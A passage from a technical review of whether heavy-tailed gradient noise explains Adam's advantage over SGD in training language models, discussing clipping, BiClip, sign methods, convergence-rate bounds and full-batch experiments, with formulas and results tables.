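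Researchers still use the older estimator. In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Zhang and Lin (2026) applied it to each weight matrix of a language model with 287 million parameters and obtained values near 2 for the attention matrices and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the second matrix of each feed-forward block (the part of a Transformer layer that processes each position separately). This doesn't fit well with the earlier finding that attention produces heavy tails by itself, although the two studies measured different things.

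Zhang and Lin's results for a small image model are harder for the theory to explain. The estimates were between about 1.12 and 1.25, which indicates tails at least as heavy as any in the language model. Yet when they trained the model's convolutional layers with either SGD or AdamW, both with global clipping, each optimizer reached 92.37% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Either pooled estimates don't measure the relevant kind of noise, or heavy tails alone don't make clipped SGD fall behind. The first explanation is quite likely, given the problems with the estimator. The other methods are also open to dispute. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four diagnostics because no single one is perfect, and found light tails throughout its own experiments.

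### Adam as a form of clipping

The link from clipping to Adam goes through RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum. If v is the running average before the current batch, RMSprop's step for one parameter is, apart from ε,

η g / √(β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²)

When g is small compared with √v, the denominator hardly depends on g, so the step is proportional to g. When g is very large, the step approaches a limit of η/√(1 − β₂). Zhang and colleagues show that the step is always within a factor of two of a clipped step with threshold √(β₂v/(1 − β₂)). This threshold is 32√v for β₂ = 0.999 and 4.4√v for β₂ = 0.95, so a gradient has to be many times its usual size before the limit has much effect.

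The match also requires a separate learning rate for each parameter, 2η/√(β₂v). RMSprop therefore both caps outliers and gives parameters with small gradients a higher learning rate. Heavy-tailed noise is a reason for the cap but not for the different learning rates. Zhang and colleagues left a convergence proof for Adam under heavy-tailed noise to future work. Later theory has studied Adam in this setting, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies the sign methods.

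### Training runs and ACClip

Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods on a six-layer Transformer-XL, a language model designed for long texts, using the small Penn Treebank dataset. Global clipping made SGD faster, but it still performed much worse than Adam. Coordinate-wise clipping brought it close to Adam. On BERT, global clipping made SGD learn faster and reach a lower final loss, but SGD still performed much worse than Adam even after extensive tuning.

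Their own optimizer, ACClip (adaptive coordinate-wise clipping), sets the caps automatically. The scale of BERT's noise changes during training, so ACClip estimates it separately for each parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
τ^α ← β₂τ^α + (1 − β₂)|g|^α
w ← w − η · min(τ/(|m| + ε), 1) · m

They found that α = 1 worked best, which makes τ a running average of the gradient's absolute size. ACClip outperformed Adam on BERT models of all three sizes they tried:

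| BERT model | Validation loss, Adam | Validation loss, ACClip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 layers | 1.907 | 1.877 |
| 12 layers | 1.718 | 1.615 |
| 24 layers | 1.432 | 1.413 |

The advantage is about 0.1 for the middle size and 0.03 or less for the others. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much these losses vary across repeated runs, so the middle result may be partly luck. The order was different on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 reached 75.4% accuracy with SGD, 73.0% with ACClip and 71.6% with Adam. This fits the claim that adaptive methods help only when the noise is heavy-tailed.

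The published algorithm doesn't make clear why ACClip did so well. The factor in front of m is at most 1, so ACClip never takes a longer step than SGD with the same momentum and learning rate. The learning rate for BERT was 0.0001, typical for Adam but far too low for SGD. As printed, ACClip should have been extremely slow, unless the gradients were much larger than usual or the code also rescaled them. If the code did rescale them, separate learning rates for each parameter may explain the result just as well as clipping does. The Transformer-XL run with ordinary coordinate-wise clipping is cleaner evidence for clipping, but the model and dataset were small.

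### Why global clipping should have been enough

Heavy-tailed noise alone does not easily explain these runs. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD with global clipping already has the best possible exponent in its convergence rate under such noise. No method that uses only noisy gradients, including Adam and coordinate-wise clipping, can have a better one. If heavy tails fully explained the gap, global clipping should have closed most of it, but it left a large gap on BERT and closed only 39% of the gap in loss in Orvieto and Gower's experiment.

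Zhang and colleagues' answer is that the constant in front of the rate may depend on the number of parameters d. They replace the bound on the whole gradient with one bound for each entry, E[|gᵢ|^α] ≤ Bᵢ^α. For strongly convex problems the error after k steps is then at most

global clipping: 16 d ‖B‖_α² / (μ (k+1)^(2(α−1)/α))
coordinate-wise clipping: 16 ‖B‖₂² / (μ (k+1)^(2(α−1)/α))

where μ measures how steeply the bowl curves, ‖B‖₂² is the sum of the squared Bᵢ, and ‖B‖_α is (Σ Bᵢ^α)^(1/α). The dependence on k is the same, and only the numerators differ.

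The factor d in the first bound is unnecessary. The ordinary length of a vector is never more than its α-length, ‖g‖ ≤ ‖g‖_α, so E[‖g‖^α] is at most ‖B‖_α^α. Without the factor d, and if all the Bᵢ are equal, the bound for global clipping is d^(2/α−1) times the bound for coordinate-wise clipping. This ratio is 1 at α = 2, so global clipping has no penalty under ordinary noise. At α = 1.5 it is d^(1/3), or 1,000 for a model with a billion parameters.

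The factor is easiest to understand when the entries are independent. Among a billion heavy-tailed entries with α = 1.5, the few largest in each batch are around a million times the typical size, and they largely determine the length of the gradient. With light tails, the length would be only about 32,000 times the typical entry. Global clipping scales down the whole vector because of these few entries, which also shrinks the useful signal in the others. Coordinate-wise clipping caps only the largest entries.

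Later theory supports the same conclusion. *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (Armacki, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same exponent for sign descent, normalization, and coordinate-wise and global clipping on nonconvex problems with symmetric noise, however heavy the tails, so the exponent doesn't favour coordinate-wise methods here either. These methods do have an advantage in how the bound depends on the number of parameters, d. In a worked example in *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (2025), the bound's leading term grows like d³ for coordinate-wise clipping and exponentially in d for global clipping.

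These comparisons are all between upper bounds, which may lie far above what happens in practice. At a rate of k^(−2/3), a factor of 1,000 in the error would mean that global clipping needs about 32,000 times as many steps. An exponential bound is uninformative for a model with millions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues argue that their bounds may be tight if the noise in different entries is independent. If a bad batch instead enlarges all entries together, the penalty for global clipping disappears, because shortening the whole vector is then the right correction. Their histograms can't distinguish these cases, since the length of the noise vector is heavy-tailed in both.

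Coordinate-wise clipping could help even if the gradients were exact, because capping each entry of the gradient also makes step sizes more equal across parameters. Its success therefore doesn't show that noise causes the gap between Adam and SGD, and Kunstner and colleagues later found that the gap persists when every step uses the whole dataset.

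## Are coordinate-wise methods robust to heavy-tailed noise?

If heavy-tailed noise explains why Adam outperforms SGD, the optimizers that train language models best should also have the strongest guarantees under such noise. Sign methods fit this prediction fairly well. Adam and normalized SGD don't, because Adam trains these models better than its guarantees would lead us to expect, and normalized SGD trains them worse.

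### BiClip

Lee, Zaheer and Li (2025), in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, looked for an optimizer that behaves like Adam but needs no more memory than SGD. Adam stores two extra numbers for every parameter, m and v. Their operator, BiClip, stores neither. It has a floor a and a cap b, and changes each gradient entry separately:

- if |gᵢ| ≤ a, the entry becomes a · sign(gᵢ)
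- if |gᵢ| lies between a and b, it stays as it is
- if |gᵢ| ≥ b, it becomes b · sign(gᵢ)

With a floor of a = 0.05 and a ceiling of b = 0.2 on each coordinate's magnitude, the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.01) becomes (0.2, 0.1, 0.05), so the ratio between coordinates shrinks from 1000:10:1 to 4:2:1. Setting a = 0 gives ordinary coordinate-wise clipping, and setting a = b gives sign descent.

Like Adam, which divides by √v, BiClip reduces large gradient entries and enlarges small ones. But it uses only the current gradient, so it can't distinguish a parameter whose gradient is always small from one whose gradient happens to be small in this batch. Only the cap on large entries protects against outliers. Heavy-tailed noise doesn't justify the floor, which enlarges small entries along with any noise they contain. Comparing BiClip with global clipping therefore tests the effect of the floor as well as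 robustness.

Lee and colleagues study distributed training, where each machine takes several steps on its own data before a coordinator combines the results. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained relative of BERT, on the GLUE collection of language tasks. These include judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). In the runs below, the coordinator averaged the models, and only the optimizer on the machines differed.

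| Optimizer on each machine | MNLI | CoLA | STS-B | Average over GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 81.13 | 0.0 | 26.76 | 61.17 |
| SGD, global clipping | 81.82 | 0.0 | 41.27 | 64.15 |
| BiClip | 85.08 | 41.40 | 84.08 | 79.12 |
| Adam | 84.97 | 41.41 | 86.21 | 80.76 |

Global clipping closes 15% of the gap between SGD's and Adam's average scores, and BiClip closes 92%. About three quarters of that gap comes from CoLA and STS-B, where SGD learned little or nothing. On MNLI, SGD is within four points of Adam. When the coordinator also used BiClip, the average rose to 84.52, compared with 82.93 when Adam was used in both places.

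The order changed on translation, where global clipping did slightly better than Adam. With a pretrained T5 model, the average of two scores was 42.15 for SGD, 43.56 for Adam in both places, 43.79 for global clipping and 44.48 for BiClip in both places. All of these runs start from a pretrained model, so they don't measure the gap in pretraining.

A small synthetic experiment is more informative about noise, because Lee and colleagues could control it. They trained a model to recover known weights from data in which most features were rare. SGD did best without added noise. As they added noise with heavier tails, SGD fell behind, while BiClip and the adaptive methods still came close to the known weights. Global clipping helped, but it also got worse as the tails grew heavier. So heavy tails can reverse the ranking of SGD and the adaptive methods, at least in a simple convex problem.

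The convergence proof doesn't cover the runs that worked best. It requires the cap to grow without limit and the floor to fall to zero during training, but Lee and colleagues kept both constant in their experiments. The rate they prove is also slow. With BiClip in both places and α above 1.5, the squared gradient norm shrinks roughly as K^(−1/8) over K steps.

### Sign methods in pretraining

In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (February 2026), Dingzhi Yu and colleagues studied the question in pretraining. They trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-2-style model with about 124 million parameters, on 2.6 billion tokens of web text and examined how the gradients of individual parameters varied between mini-batches. The histograms had heavier tails than a normal distribution, whereas *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* found no power laws in single parameters.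 Yu's team estimated the tail exponent with a method from Şimşekli and colleagues that has known weaknesses.

They also found that the noise grows roughly in proportion to the gradient, both for single parameters and for whole weight matrices, at the start of training and at step 4,000. Their noise assumption allows for this:

E[|gᵢ − ∇ᵢf|^α] ≤ σ₀ᵢ^α + σ₁ᵢ^α |∇ᵢf|^α

Under this assumption they prove that Signum, Lion and Muon (which applies a similar operation to whole weight matrices) reach the optimal rate without clipping. The proof for Signum shows where the exponent comes from. Write ρ for 1 − β, so that the momentum averages over about 1/ρ gradients. If the noise doesn't depend on the gradient, the average gradient over K steps is at most a constant times

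Δ/(ηK) + ηL/ρ + σ ρ^((α−1)/α)

plus a term for the first few steps. Δ is how far the initial loss lies above the minimum, L the total curvature and σ the total noise. The first term is large if the steps are too short to get anywhere. The second arises because the momentum contains gradients from places the parameters have already left, and it grows with the length of the memory. The third is the noise that remains after averaging. An outlier can spoil the sign of the momentum, but it can't make the step longer than η.

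The best learning rate makes the first two terms equal, at √(ΔL/(ρK)) each. Setting this equal to the third term gives a ρ that shrinks like K^(−α/(3α−2)), and an error of

K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2))

Zhang and colleagues proved the same exponent for global clipping. At α = 1.5, ρ shrinks like K^(−0.6) and the error like K^(−0.2). Momentum should be higher when the tails are heavier or training is longer.

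In the nanoGPT runs, Lion was 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon was 1.32 times as fast. Lion's 7% lead is weak evidence because better tuning could increase or decrease it. AdamW and Lion shared a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, although Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6. Muon's lead is more reliable, since Wen and colleagues found similar speedups on small models. Neither result shows that robustness to noise is the cause, and the paper gives no AdamW convergence rate for comparison.

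### What one outlier does to Adam

Adam is harder to analyse than Signum because an outlier gradient affects both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step, and usually affects the denominator for much longer.

Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 in every batch except one, where it is −100, and β₁ is 0.9. The table shows the parameter's step as a multiple of its normal step. A minus sign means the parameter moves the wrong way. The last column shows how much less the parameter moves in total than in a run without the outlier, measured in normal steps.

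| Optimizer | At the outlier | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later | Movement lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | −9.1 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 101 |
| Signum | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −2.7 | −0.76 | 0.32 | 0.46 | about 1,570 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −0.41 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 1.0 | about 100 |

With β₂ = 0.999, the outlier's share of v takes almost 700 steps to halve, while the momentum recovers after about 50. In between, the parameter moves at a third of its normal speed even though the gradient and momentum are correct. With β₂ = 0.95, the usual value for language models, most of this slowdown disappears.

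The effect of an outlier depends on its size relative to the parameter's usual gradients, so the example exaggerates the problem for a parameter that is already noisy. If the gradients normally had a standard deviation of 10 around their mean of 1, √v would already be about 10, and a single gradient of −100 would raise it by only 5% at β₂ = 0.999.

### Guarantees for Adam and AdaGrad

Zhang and colleagues argued that Adam works because it resembles clipping. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin et al., 2024) showed that this resemblance doesn't make Adam as reliable as clipped SGD. To fail with probability at most δ, clipped SGD needs a number of steps that grows only with a power of log(1/δ). The paper constructs a convex problem on which Adam without clipping needs a number of steps that grows with a power of 1/δ. If that power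 were 1/2, making a failure 100 times rarer would take 10 times as many steps.

Adam is unreliable in this example even though the noise has finite variance. Clipping restores the logarithmic dependence, though Chezhegov and colleagues prove this mainly for "Norm" versions of the optimizers, which divide the whole gradient by a single number. They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on two GLUE tasks, and Adam did significantly better with clipping when the noise was heavy-tailed. The benefit seems smaller in pretraining, where Orvieto and Gower found that Adam did only slightly worse without clipping.

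AdaGrad is easier to handle, because its denominator adds up squared gradients and never forgets any. Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, proves that it converges without clipping if α is above 4/3. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error shrinks like

K^(−(3α−4)/(4α))

At α = 1.5 this is K^(−0.083), far slower than the optimal K^(−0.2). But AdaGrad can be run without knowing α, whereas the optimal rate for clipping depends on thresholds and learning rates chosen using α. Liu also proves a lower bound showing that AdaGrad can't quite reach the optimal rate. That bound is close to optimal, so AdaGrad may converge much faster than its guaranteed rate.

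Liu regards the result as the first concrete theoretical evidence that adaptive methods have an advantage over SGD under heavy-tailed noise. But it is weak evidence for giving each parameter its own step size, because AdaGrad-Norm, which uses a single step size for all parameters, has the same guarantee as AdaGrad. If the loss is bounded, AdaGrad-Norm has a better guarantee, with error that shrinks like K^(−(α−1)/(2α)) for every α above 1.

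### The open problem of June 2026

In *Open Problem*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ask whether AdamW can match the optimal rate they had proved for sign methods. They point out that if it can't, heavy-tailed noise could help to explain the advantage of Lion and Muon, but if it can, that advantage must have another source.

They proved one partial result in Adam's favour and one against it. The result in Adam's favour is an optimal rate for a weighted gradient, which weights each entry by Adam's current step size for that parameter. The proof requires β₁ = β₂. Because the step sizes shrink after an outlier, the weighted gradient can also be small while the gradient itself is still large.

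They constructed a problem that exploits the loophole against Adam. A single parameter has to move along a corridor where the true gradient is constant. Most batches have a gradient of the right sign, so sign descent makes steady progress. Rare outliers of the wrong sign keep v so large that Adam barely moves, and it doesn't leave the corridor before training ends for certain settings with a long memory. The construction assumes ε = 0 and doesn't apply to all values of β₁, β₂ and the learning rate.

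*The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, July 2026) proves that a version of Adam converges for α above 4/3, in a weaker sense suited to non-smooth losses. This version uses one denominator for the whole gradient, so it lacks the per-coordinate step sizes that distinguish ordinary Adam from SGD. Even with finite variance, halving the target error takes about 90 times as many steps, compared with 11 times for an optimal method. Clipping the updates to a known radius restores the optimal rate.

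A more direct answer came from Kim and Fan (2026), in *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, who showed that the rate depends on ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Adam normally has one ε for all parameters. For α below 2, Kim and Fan prove that the error of this version can't always shrink faster than

K^(−(α−1)/(2α))

This holds for any learning rate, β₁, β₂ and ε, even if they change during training in response to earlier gradients.

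Their hard problem has one misleading parameter and many useful ones. The misleading parameter's gradient has the wrong sign in almost every batch. A very rare, huge gradient of the right sign makes the average correct, but with a probability of at least 7/8 it never occurs during training. Adam takes large steps for parameters with consistent gradients, so it keeps moving this one the wrong way. The useful parameters come in pairs. In each batch, one member of the pair, chosen at random, has a positive gradient and the other has a negative gradient of slightly smaller magnitude. Each useful parameter's gradient therefore keeps changing sign, and Adam moves it slowly. A larger ε slows the misleading parameter, but it slows the useful ones at least as much, so the misleading parameter's wrong moves cancel the useful ones' progress for any ε.

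The number of parameters in this construction grows slowly with the number of steps. At α = 1.5, a million steps need roughly 200 parameters. The result therefore rules out a fast rate that holds for models of every size, but not a fast rate for one fixed model as training goes on.

A separate εᵢ for each parameter restores the optimal rate. Kim and Fan set it to

εᵢ = (1 − β₂)^(−(2−α)/(2α)) · max(σᵢ, σ · Lᵢ/L)

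where σᵢ and Lᵢ bound the parameter's noise and curvature, and σ and L are their sums over all parameters. With α = 1.5 and β₂ = 0.999, the first factor is 3.2, so εᵢ is at least three times the parameter's noise level. The customary ε of 10⁻⁸ is negligible by comparison. With such a large εᵢ, Adam comes close to SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter, and √v matters mainly when an outlier arrives. To choose the εᵢ, one would also have to know the noise and curvature of every parameter in advance. The theorem shows that Adam's form of update allows the optimal rate, but it describes an optimizer that nobody trains language models with.

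Kim and Fan also prove that a shared ε is enough if no parameter's noise or curvature is much larger than the average. The obstacle is thus the combination of heavy-tailed noise and unequal scales across parameters. When the variance is finite (α = 2), both exponents are 1/4 and the lower bound is no worse than the optimal rate.

Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, prove that standard Adam, with bias correction and a shared ε, converges without clipping if the loss is Hölder smooth. This means that the gradient changes between two points by at most a constant times their distance to the power h, for some h between 0 and 1. The proof requires 1 + h ≤ α. Most theory assumes h = 1, which leaves only α = 2, so under that assumption the result doesn't cover infinite variance. The proof also requires β₁ to fall to zero during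 training, whereas in practice it stays near 0.9.

Their second result concerns an optimizer that draws examples at random from a fixed dataset. The noise then has a finite variance, and Adam converges at the usual rate for h = 1. Heavy tails still affect the constants, which can grow with the size of the dataset. Suppose the gradient noise of an example exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5. The mean square of the noise is then typically around 400 in a million examples and around 4,000 in a billion.

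### Optimal rates and actual training

Normalized SGD is the clearest test of whether these rates explain the gap, because it changes only the gradient's length. Liu recounts that in 2025 both Hübler et al. and Liu and Zhou proved that normalized SGD with momentum reaches the optimal exponent without clipping. They also proved a slower rate for when α and the problem's other properties are unknown.

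The table compares the exponents at α = 1.5. The last column gives the factor by which the number of steps must grow to halve the error. For Adam with a shared ε, this factor is a lower bound on the worst case, and for the other methods it follows from the proven guarantee.

| Method | Error after K steps | At α = 1.5 | Steps to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped or normalized SGD, tuned for α | K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) | K^(−0.2) | × 32 |
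| Signum, Lion, Muon, tuned for α | K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) | K^(−0.2) | × 32 |
| Adam, separate εᵢ | K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) | K^(−0.2) | × 32 |
| Normalized SGD, α unknown | K^(−(α−1)/(2α)) | K^(−0.167) | × 64 |
| Adam, shared ε | no better than K^(−(α−1)/(2α)) | K^(−0.167) | at least × 64 |
| AdaGrad | K^(−(3α−4)/(4α)) | K^(−0.083) | × 4,096 |

The methods rank differently in actual training. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* includes a nanoGPT run in which normalized SGD ended far behind Lion and Muon, despite having the same exponent. The paper's list of settings omits the learning rate for normalized SGD, so poor tuning may have widened the gap. But the result agrees with Orvieto and Gower's, where the loss for SGD with global clipping remained 0.55 higher than Adam's. Adam with a shared ε has a worse exponent in the table than normalized SGD or SGD with global clipping,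 but it trains language models much better than both.

So robustness in this sense isn't enough to make an optimizer good at language modelling, and Adam performs well without an optimal guarantee. As with global clipping, the exponents don't explain why using a single factor for all parameters works so much worse than treating each parameter separately.

Part of the answer may be in the constants in front of the rates. The bound for Signum limits the sum of the absolute gradient entries, while the bound for normalized SGD limits the length of the gradient. With finite variance, if all parameters have equal curvature, noise and gradients, both bounds allow entries of about the same size. If a few parameters have nearly all the curvature and noise, but the gradient is spread evenly over all d parameters, the bound for Signum is better by a factor of about √d, or 11,000 for a model the size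 of nanoGPT. This advantage comes from differences between parameters and exists even without heavy tails.

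## The gap without noise, and the comparison with sign descent

If noise causes the gap between SGD and Adam, the gap should disappear in training without noise. Computing every gradient on the whole training set removes the noise and turns SGD into ordinary gradient descent. Each step then takes a full pass through the data, so this is practical only for small datasets. Kunstner and colleagues trained models this way in 2023 and found that the gap remained.

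### Training on the whole dataset at every step

Kunstner and his co-authors trained models on three language tasks. They trained a two-layer Transformer to predict words in Penn Treebank (PTB), and a six-layer Transformer-XL to do the same on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained version of BERT, to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset. For comparison, they trained convolutional networks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the second of which contains handwritten digits. They used five batch sizes for each task, and the largest contained the whole dataset except for at most 0.5% of the examples.

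They tuned the step size separately for each optimizer and batch size, ran three random seeds, and compared the methods by training loss. They used a constant step size, momentum of either 0 or 0.9, and Adam's default β₂ of 0.999.

On the language tasks, Adam's lead over SGD was at least as large in full-batch training as with small batches. On PTB, Adam ended at a lower loss than it had with small batches, while SGD ended at a higher one. Even Adam without momentum beat SGD with momentum.

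But the full-batch runs had far fewer steps. On PTB they had 3,200, compared with 165,900 for the smallest batches, so Kunstner and his co-authors also compared the optimizers after a similar number of steps, as far as they could. On WikiText-2, 320 full-batch steps took 8 to 10 hours, and a hundred times as many would have taken over a month.

| Task | Smallest batch | Steps when compared | Full batch | Steps when compared |
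| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTB | 16 | 3,320 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
| WikiText-2 | 20 | 815 | 16,240 | 320 |
| SQuAD | 32 | 2,741 | 87,680 | 60 |

In this comparison, the gap grew with batch size on the language tasks. PTB is the best evidence because its runs had nearly equal numbers of steps. On the other two tasks, the large-batch runs had fewer steps. Srećković and colleagues later found that the gap narrows as training goes on, so a run of 60 steps might show a wide gap only because it is short.

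The loss curves also show that Adam benefits more than SGD from the lower noise of larger batches. Beyond a certain batch size, SGD's loss fell by about the same amount per step however large the batch was. Adam reached a given loss in fewer steps when the batches were larger. If noise had been slowing SGD, larger batches should have helped it too.

The Transformers used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so even their full-batch gradients were slightly noisy. Kunstner and his co-authors repeated the full-batch runs on PTB and WikiText-2 without dropout and saw the same pattern. The results on image tasks were less clear. On CIFAR-10, SGD improved with batch size about as much as Adam did. They suspect this is due to batch normalization, which that network used but the Transformers did not.

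### Length and direction

Kunstner and his co-authors added two simpler methods in their second experiment, and tuned and ran both at the same batch sizes as before. Normalized gradient descent changes only the length of each step, while sign descent also changes its direction.

With small batches, sign descent did badly, losing to normalized gradient descent and sometimes to plain SGD. In full-batch training, it beat normalized gradient descent. As batch size grew, normalized gradient descent improved at first and then levelled off, while sign descent kept improving. With momentum, sign descent closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam.

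Sign descent needs large batches because a noisy gradient often has the wrong sign. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability that an entry has the right sign is, as *Dissecting Adam* shows,

ρ = ½ + ½ erf(|∇| / (√2 σ))

where ∇ is the true gradient of that parameter, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and erf is the error function. Suppose σ is ten times the true gradient. The sign is then right 54% of the time and wrong 46% of the time, so on average the parameter moves in the right direction by only 0.08 of a step. With a batch 100 times as large, σ equals the true gradient, the sign is right 84% of the time, and the average movement is 0.68 of a step. SGD's average movement is the same in both cases.

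These results apply to global clipping because normalized gradient descent is global clipping with a very low threshold. The full-batch runs had no bad batches, so the advantage of normalized over plain gradient descent can't have come from protection against outliers. Without momentum, a good learning rate schedule could have given plain gradient descent the same advantage, but the runs had no schedule. So even without noise, rescaling the whole gradient helps somewhat but leaves a gap that sign descent can mostly close. The experiment didn't include higher clipping thresholds, but they also leave the direction of the gradient unchanged.

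Srećković and colleagues separated the effects of step length and direction in a more realistic setting, a 160-million-parameter model with batches of 1,024 sequences. They used grafting, which combines the direction of one optimizer's step with the length of another's. Steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination did about as badly as SGD.

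*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) repeats the comparison between normalized gradient descent and sign descent on a linear model, a one-layer Transformer and a small image network. In each case, changing the direction of the update mattered more than changing its length. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, found the same ranking in a much simpler model that learns only how often each word occurs. With exact gradients, Adam and sign descent clearly beat gradient descent and normalized gradient descent.

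### Limits of the full-batch experiments

The full-batch runs show that the gap can occur without noise, but with small batches noise could still add to the gap or change how training proceeds. Kunstner and his co-authors say that heavy-tailed noise may still be the better description of small-batch training. But if noise were the main cause, the gap should be widest with small batches, and they found the opposite.

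The datasets were tiny. PTB has about 930,000 tokens, less than two batches in Orvieto and Gower's main experiment. A full batch on PTB is therefore not unusually large by current standards, but the model trained on the same text 3,200 times, whereas most language models train on most of their text once or a few times.

This repetition probably made the gap smaller. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Adam and then switched some copies to SGD. With 80 passes over 10 million tokens of simple stories, SGD was slower than Adam but also got close to zero training loss. With one pass over a billion tokens of web text, SGD stayed behind Adam.

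The constant step size and fixed momentum are more serious problems, because both may have put SGD at a disadvantage. Kunstner and his co-authors acknowledge that a warm-up or a falling step size might have helped SGD. Momentum of 0.9 may also have been too low, because SGD depends more on momentum as batches grow. SGD's settings may therefore have been least suitable in the full-batch runs, where the gap was widest.

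The gap still grew with batch size in later experiments without these weaknesses. Srećković and colleagues found this, as did Zhang, Islamov and their co-authors, who trained a 50-million-parameter model on web text with tuned momentum, clipping, and a learning rate that rose and then fell. At a batch size of 1,024, their final training loss was 3.995 with SGD and 3.683 with Adam. These experiments used mini-batches, so they support the trend but aren't direct tests of training without noise.

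### What Adam adds to the sign

Sign descent comes close to Adam in full-batch training but falls far behind it with small batches. So Adam must differ from sign descent in some way that helps when gradients are noisy.

In this example, parameter A has a gradient of 0.01 in every batch. Parameter B's gradient alternates between 4 and −2, so it has an average of 1 and a variance of 9. The table shows the steps in units of the learning rate once the running averages have settled, with β = 0.95 for all averages.

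| Method | Step for A | Step for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Normalized SGD | 0.004 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Sign of each gradient, then momentum | 1 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Signum (momentum, then sign) | 1 | 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 0.29 to 0.34 |

SGD moves B about 100 times as far as A because B's gradients are larger. Signum moves both equally. Adam moves A about three times as far as B. A's gradient is tiny but perfectly consistent, so A takes a full step. B's gradient averages 1 but has a typical size of √10, or about 3.2, so B takes about a third of a step.

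Normalized SGD and the method that takes signs first hardly move B. Both reduce its gradients to 1 and −1 before averaging, so the gradients cancel even though their true average is positive. In a real model, normalization does less damage because the length of the whole gradient varies less between batches than a single entry does. This may be why normalized gradient descent beat sign descent with small batches. Kunstner and his co-authors took the signs first, so their results probably understate how well Signum would have done. Orvieto and Gower tried both orders on language models and found that taking the signs first was worse.

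Adam's treatment of B follows from its variance factor, 1/√(1 + s²/m²), which shortens a sign step when the estimated variance s² is large compared with the squared momentum m². Balles and Hennig also asked what the best factor would be. Suppose we want the sign of the true gradient, but have only the sign of a noisy one, which is right with probability ρ. If we multiply the noisy sign by γ, the average squared error is

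γ² − 2γ(2ρ − 1) + 1

which is smallest at γ = 2ρ − 1. This is 1 if the sign is certain and 0 if it is no better than a coin toss. Adam's factor is close to this ideal. When the noise is as large as the true gradient, the ideal is 0.68 and Adam's factor is 0.71. When the noise is ten times as large, they are 0.08 and 0.10.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Adam applies the factor to the sign of the momentum, which is much more reliable than the sign of a single gradient. With β = 0.95, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.16 times its original size. If the noise in single gradients is ten times the true gradient, the best factor for the sign of the momentum is therefore 0.47. Adam's factor is about 0.10, which is too small by this criterion. The criterion may not be the right one, though, since a step close to the true sign doesn't necessarily lower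 the loss most.

### Early evidence on the variance factor

Balles and Hennig tested the sign and the variance factor separately by comparing four methods, all with momentum: SGD, sign descent, Adam, and a version of SGD that shrinks each parameter's step according to the relative variance of its gradient. On three image tasks, the results depended mostly on whether a method used the sign. Adding the variance factor sometimes improved the results and never made them worse.

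On their one language task, by contrast, the two methods without the sign did better. But the model was a small recurrent network that predicted *War and Peace* one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 83, so the result is weak evidence about Transformers that choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, shuffled the variance factors at random among the parameters in one version and replaced them with their average in another. Neither change made much difference on two small image networks, so they concluded that the variance factors play a secondary role.

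On language models, the variance factor seems to matter more, because Signum trains them more slowly than Adam even after careful tuning. *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed Adam's lead over Signum with ten random seeds on models of 320 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

If Adam's lead came only from handling noise better, it should be larger with small batches. For the smaller model, the perplexities that Eschenhagen et al. report correspond to a lead of 0.07 in loss at a batch size of 64 and 0.12 at 256. But the models trained on the same number of tokens at both batch sizes, so those with the larger batches took a quarter as many steps. With eight times as many tokens, the lead at a batch size of 256 fell to 0.03. The results therefore don't separate the effect of noise from the effect of short training.

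### Adam as an estimate of mean and variance

Balles and Hennig treated v − m² as an approximate estimate of the gradient's variance. Orvieto and Gower showed that it is an exact running estimate when Adam's two momentum parameters are equal, which they also found to be a nearly optimal setting for language models. With β₁ = β₂ = β, expanding one update of both averages gives

new (v − m²) = β · old (v − m²) + β(1 − β)(g − old m)²

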